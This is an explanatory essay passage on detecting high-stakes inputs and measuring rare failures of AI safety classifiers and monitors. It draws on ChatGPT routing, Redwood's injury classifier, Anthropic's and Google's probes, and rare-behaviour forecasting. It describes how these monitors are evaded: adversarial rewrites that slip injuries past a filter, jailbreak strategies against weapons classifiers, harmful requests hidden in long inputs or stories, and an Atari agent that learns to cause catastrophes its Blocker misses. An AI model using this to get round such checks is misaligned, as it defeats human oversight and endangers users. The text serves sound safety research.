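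ChatGPT already had a router that sent harder questions to a slower model that reasons before it answers. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

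The test version had a broader trigger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to a single message, after which ChatGPT could return to the user's chosen model. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Many users objected to the routing. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn it off and often could not tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose the model that suits their tolerance for risk. People who paid for a particular model were especially annoyed.

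A false alarm has a different effect in ChatGPT than in Claude Code. The ChatGPT user still gets an answer, but from a model they didn't choose, perhaps in the middle of a personal conversation. Switching per message limits this to the messages the router flags, but the router then has to detect the stakes again each time, even if a later message looks harmless without the earlier ones. OpenAI's announcements didn't include the router's miss rate or false-alarm rate.

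### Teaching the student instead

OpenAI changed the routing about a month after announcing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, on October 3, 2025 to better recognize and respond to distress. OpenAI reported that the updated model handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, so the router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

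An operator can train the student to handle a high-stakes category of input instead of escalating it. Once the student errs no more often than the teacher on those inputs, escalating them no longer reduces errors.

Training the student also makes the router's own mistakes less important. Suppose the router misses a share m of grave messages, the fast model answers a grave message badly with probability p_S, and the reasoning model does so with probability p_T. The share of grave messages that get a bad answer is

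m·p_S + (1 − m)·p_T

If m is 20%, p_S is 10% and p_T is 3%, the share is 4.4%. If training also lowers p_S to 3%, the share is 3% however many messages the router misses. The training helps only people who already use the retrained model, because a missed message from someone who had selected an older model still went to that model.

The approach only works for dangers developers can identify beforehand. OpenAI knew that distress was a serious category, and it could ask experts what a good response looks like. Nobody at the hospital would have known to train its student on the two similar tablets. OpenAI also compared overall performance, and two models with the same average can still differ in how often they make a rare, terrible mistake.

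Saving money is another reason for a company to prefer this approach. In December 2025, OpenAI made its cheapest model the default for free users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that the company had stopped sending sensitive messages to a reasoning model, partly on the grounds that the newer GPT-5.2 Instant could handle them better.

By late 2026 OpenAI seems to rely mainly on the default model. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from October, explains how users choose a model and how long it thinks, and mentions extra checks for some risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. It doesn't mention switching models for emotional conversations, though OpenAI could still be doing so. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes tests of how the model handles mental health conversations with simulated users, and the first tests of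 its behaviour with people under 18.

### Alerts to parents

Some grave messages need a response from someone outside the conversation, which a better-trained student model cannot provide. In September 2025 OpenAI also promised to notify parents when ChatGPT detected that their child was in acute distress. Escalating to a person in this way still requires the system to recognize the stakes.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the teen version of ChatGPT in 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

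The stakes in these conversations were plain from the text, so they should have been among the easiest for a classifier to recognize. The classifier may have recognized them even though no alert was sent. OpenAI may have set a high threshold to avoid alarming parents needlessly, or the system may require more evidence than a new account provides. An outside tester sees only whether an alert arrives, and so cannot tell whether the classifier missed the danger or detected it without meeting the conditions for an alert.

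## How rare can missed catastrophes be made?

A dozen test accounts were enough to reveal a problem with ChatGPT's alerts to parents. It takes far more tests to show that a system almost never misses a danger, because rarer failures take more testing to find.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a detector misses a share p of catastrophes, the probability that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When that probability is below 5%, a tester who sees no misses can rule out p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

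Any miss during testing weakens the result. The bound is about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two.

This is about three times the 990,000 tests that Hubinger's formula gave for a similar goal. His formula averages over all possible failure rates, while the 3/n rule gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence that the rate is low enough.

Only high-stakes inputs can be used to measure a stakes classifier's miss rate. If one input in 10,000 is high-stakes, a tester has to go through 30 million ordinary inputs to find 3,000 of them, and 30 billion to find three million. Developers therefore write test cases or search for them, so the bound on the miss rate covers only inputs like those test cases.

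The trials also have to be independent and correctly labelled. Three thousand small variations on 30 invoices are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Reviewers who mislabel one case in every 1,000 cannot confirm a miss rate of one in a million.

### A network that learned when to intervene

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to eliminate missed catastrophes in Atari games. A person watched a learning agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A small image-recognition network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would err towards blocking.

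The method worked in two games with simple catastrophes. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong and avoid shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. It learned to play both games well without causing a catastrophe, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped other agents from entering the forbidden area, including one that had previously been rewarded for doing so.

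In Road Runner, where the player flees from a coyote, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the level and score more points. An early Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen, wait in the corner and let the coyote catch it, and deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

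The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, or one in every 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005, fifty times higher. A test that ended after ten million frames would have missed the early Blocker's worst failure, because the agent kept producing new situations as it learned.

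When nobody blocked their catastrophic actions, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though they received a large penalty for each one. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. A student that continues to learn after adversarial training could also forget, so it may need a detector.

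Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, so labelling would have taken 110 days if it had started with such an agent. The safer an agent is, the longer it takes to collect examples of its failures by watching it. The researchers suggested deliberately looking for catastrophes instead.

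### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did this in 2022 with a task in which any injury to a fictional character counted as a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the probability was too high, the system tried another sentence, up to 100 times.

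Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the system used a sentence only if the classifier rated an injury extremely unlikely. This rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Raters still preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The strict threshold did little harm because a story can continue in many ways, so the system could try another sentence after a false alarm. With the final classifier, it failed to find an acceptable sentence for just 13 of 5,000 prompts. A question about a child's dose has far fewer acceptable answers, so the same false-alarm rate would be a much bigger problem for a hospital.

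The researchers then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and trained it on what they found. They used three methods:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

The three rounds added about 19,000 labelled examples to the training data. The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all of them.

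| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury, so filtering cut the rate roughly a thousandfold. Almost all of that reduction came from the cautious threshold, which the original classifier also used. The apparent improvement from 0.0030% with the original classifier to 0.0022% with the final one is well within the margin of error. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues give a 95% range of 0 to 0.0056% for the final classifier and warn that the true uncertainty is probably greater.

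Contractors labelled about 100,000 sentences for this test. Two misses among 2,447 injuries is a miss rate of 0.08%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.26%. Even a test this large could not show that the miss rate is as low as one in 1,000.

Some of the misses were also debatable. The classifiers tested missed four different sentences in total, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. The sentence that every classifier missed only implied that somebody had died in the past. When misses are this rare, the definition of an injury affects the measured miss rate as much as the classifier does.

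Adversarial training made failures only about twice as hard to find on purpose. A contractor with the tool still needed just 26 minutes to find one, although only about one filtered sentence in 45,000 contained an injury. A very low failure rate on ordinary inputs therefore gives little protection against someone looking for failures.

### Redwood's reassessment

The project originally aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that the team fell "well short" of this aim and that its first announcement was too positive. Adversarial training did not reduce the failure rate on random inputs or eliminate the worst failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier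 put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%.

The team suggested several reasons:

- The contractors' instructions were to get the lowest possible score for a sentence that still contained an injury. Most of their examples were therefore borderline, and the classifier saw few blatant failures in training.
- The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool. It may have learned to recognize their favourite tricks without becoming more reliable elsewhere.
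- The classifier was too small to learn much from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training to be harmless.

Redwood Research did not consider this proof that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have improved the result. It also wanted future tasks to involve catastrophes that require competence, such as hacking a data centre. A classifier can miss an injury because it does not understand the sentence, and a larger model might fix that without teaching researchers anything about deliberate misbehaviour. However, the hospital's student that confuses two tablets is more like the injury classifier than like an AI that hacks its own data centre.

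### Screening all traffic at low cost

Anthropic has since built classifiers that protect a deployed model against one kind of high-stakes request, requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

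Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by using a cascade. An activation probe reads the internal state of Claude, Anthropic's model, while it writes an answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining the probe and classifier helps because their errors overlap less than those of two separate language models.

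The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange that ends dangerously may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t in the text the weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, higher for more likely harm, and τ controls how unevenly the weight is spread. Positions where the probe suspects harm dominate the training. It can rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it heavily.

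The researchers compared four systems. They paid people to look for "high-risk" failures, in which a single strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
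| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In December 2025, the team ran the last system on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared 99% of them, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

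The savings are clear, but the improvement in reliability is less certain. If the new system were no better than the previous generation, a test with this many attempts would still find at most one failure about 15% of the time. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but people refine a strategy over many attempts. The 3/n rule does not apply for the same reason. The figures measure how hard the system is to break, not what share of dangerous requests it misses.

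A test on about 7,000 stored exchanges comes closer to measuring a miss rate. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts to obtain dangerous information got past the probe when it was used alone. Adding the second classifier lowered that figure. The 1.4% rate is far higher than one in 198,000 mainly because it counts single answers, while the smaller figure counts only strategies that work on most of the questions.

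The second stage dismisses most of the false alarms, as in auto mode, so the probe can use a much lower threshold for flagging requests than a classifier that refuses them itself.

Developers have continued to reduce false alarms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic said that an August update made Claude Fable 5 fall back to a more restricted response 85% less often on biology questions. Anthropic credits a more accurate classifier, but a looser threshold would also reduce false alarms. The report doesn't include the miss rates before and after the update, which are needed to tell how much the update reduced safety, if at all.

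### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Google has deployed similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports misses and false alarms separately for different kinds of input. The table compares three of the paper's probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

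| Input | Simple average probe | Attention probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful requests disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
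| False alarms on ordinary short inputs | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary very long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The attention probe shows why a bound applies only to inputs like those tested. It missed 10% of short harmful requests, but 88% of those within long inputs of up to about a million tokens. Testing more short inputs would not have revealed this. The probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a few harmful lines barely change the average. Google's selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Training the attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

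Google chose its thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms. Its formula weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, this amounts to treating one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. That may suit ordinary hacking requests, but an operator trying to prevent a catastrophe would choose a much lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

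Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the roughly 8% of inputs with intermediate scores go to Flash. This cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide enough that Flash alone could be the better of the two.

### Asking the model to assess itself

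A language model can also classify its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then outputs whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and generates only a few more words.

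At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high-priority. It therefore missed 6% of the high-priority conversations, compared with 22% overall, which fits Christiano's expectation that the most serious dangers are the easiest to notice. But as with the stakes probes, both figures only measure agreement with another model. The assessment also comes after the response, so it is more useful for finding misuse than for preventing a single catastrophic answer. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

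None of these miss rates covers traffic that a classifier never receives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports on a gap in coverage that lasted 11 months. If a share u of dangerous inputs bypasses a classifier with miss rate m, the overall miss rate is u + (1 − u)m. If the classifier misses one dangerous input in a million and one in 1,000 bypasses it, the overall miss rate is about 1,000 times higher than the classifier's own. At very low miss rates, an operator may gain more from checking that the classifier runs on all traffic than from improving it.

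### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of failures that ordinary testing would probably never encounter. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, Alignment Research Center, 2024) compares methods for doing this on small language models. The rare event was the model choosing a particular word or word fragment as its next token. Wu and Hilton used about four billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that many ordinary samples and no failures, the 3/n rule can only show that the probability is below about one in 22,000.

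Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the event more likely, samples them more often and gives them less weight to compensate. If it samples a kind of input 1,000 times as often as that kind occurs in normal use, it counts each failure on such an input as one-thousandth of a failure. Activation extrapolation instead records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and estimates how often they would reach the values that produce the event.

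Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. But importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that cause the failure, so it cannot handle triggers such as the factors of RSA-2048. Extrapolation does not need such inputs, so the Center has kept looking for methods that work from a network's structure.

A model's answers vary, so each query has some probability of producing a given harmful behaviour, even if it almost never does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) estimates this probability for a limited set of queries and measures how the highest value grows with the number of queries. The growth was regular enough to extrapolate to much larger numbers of queries. Roughly, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability towards zero by a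 constant factor.

For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^-4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of a million about one in 60. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour.

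The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested, on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power. They were more accurate than forecasts from a log-normal curve, a standard model for quantities that vary over a wide range. A developer could use them to decide whether a model needs more work before release, but the test queries have to resemble those in real use. If the developer tested only short inputs and users submit million-token ones, the forecast can be wrong for the same reason that Google's attention probe failed.
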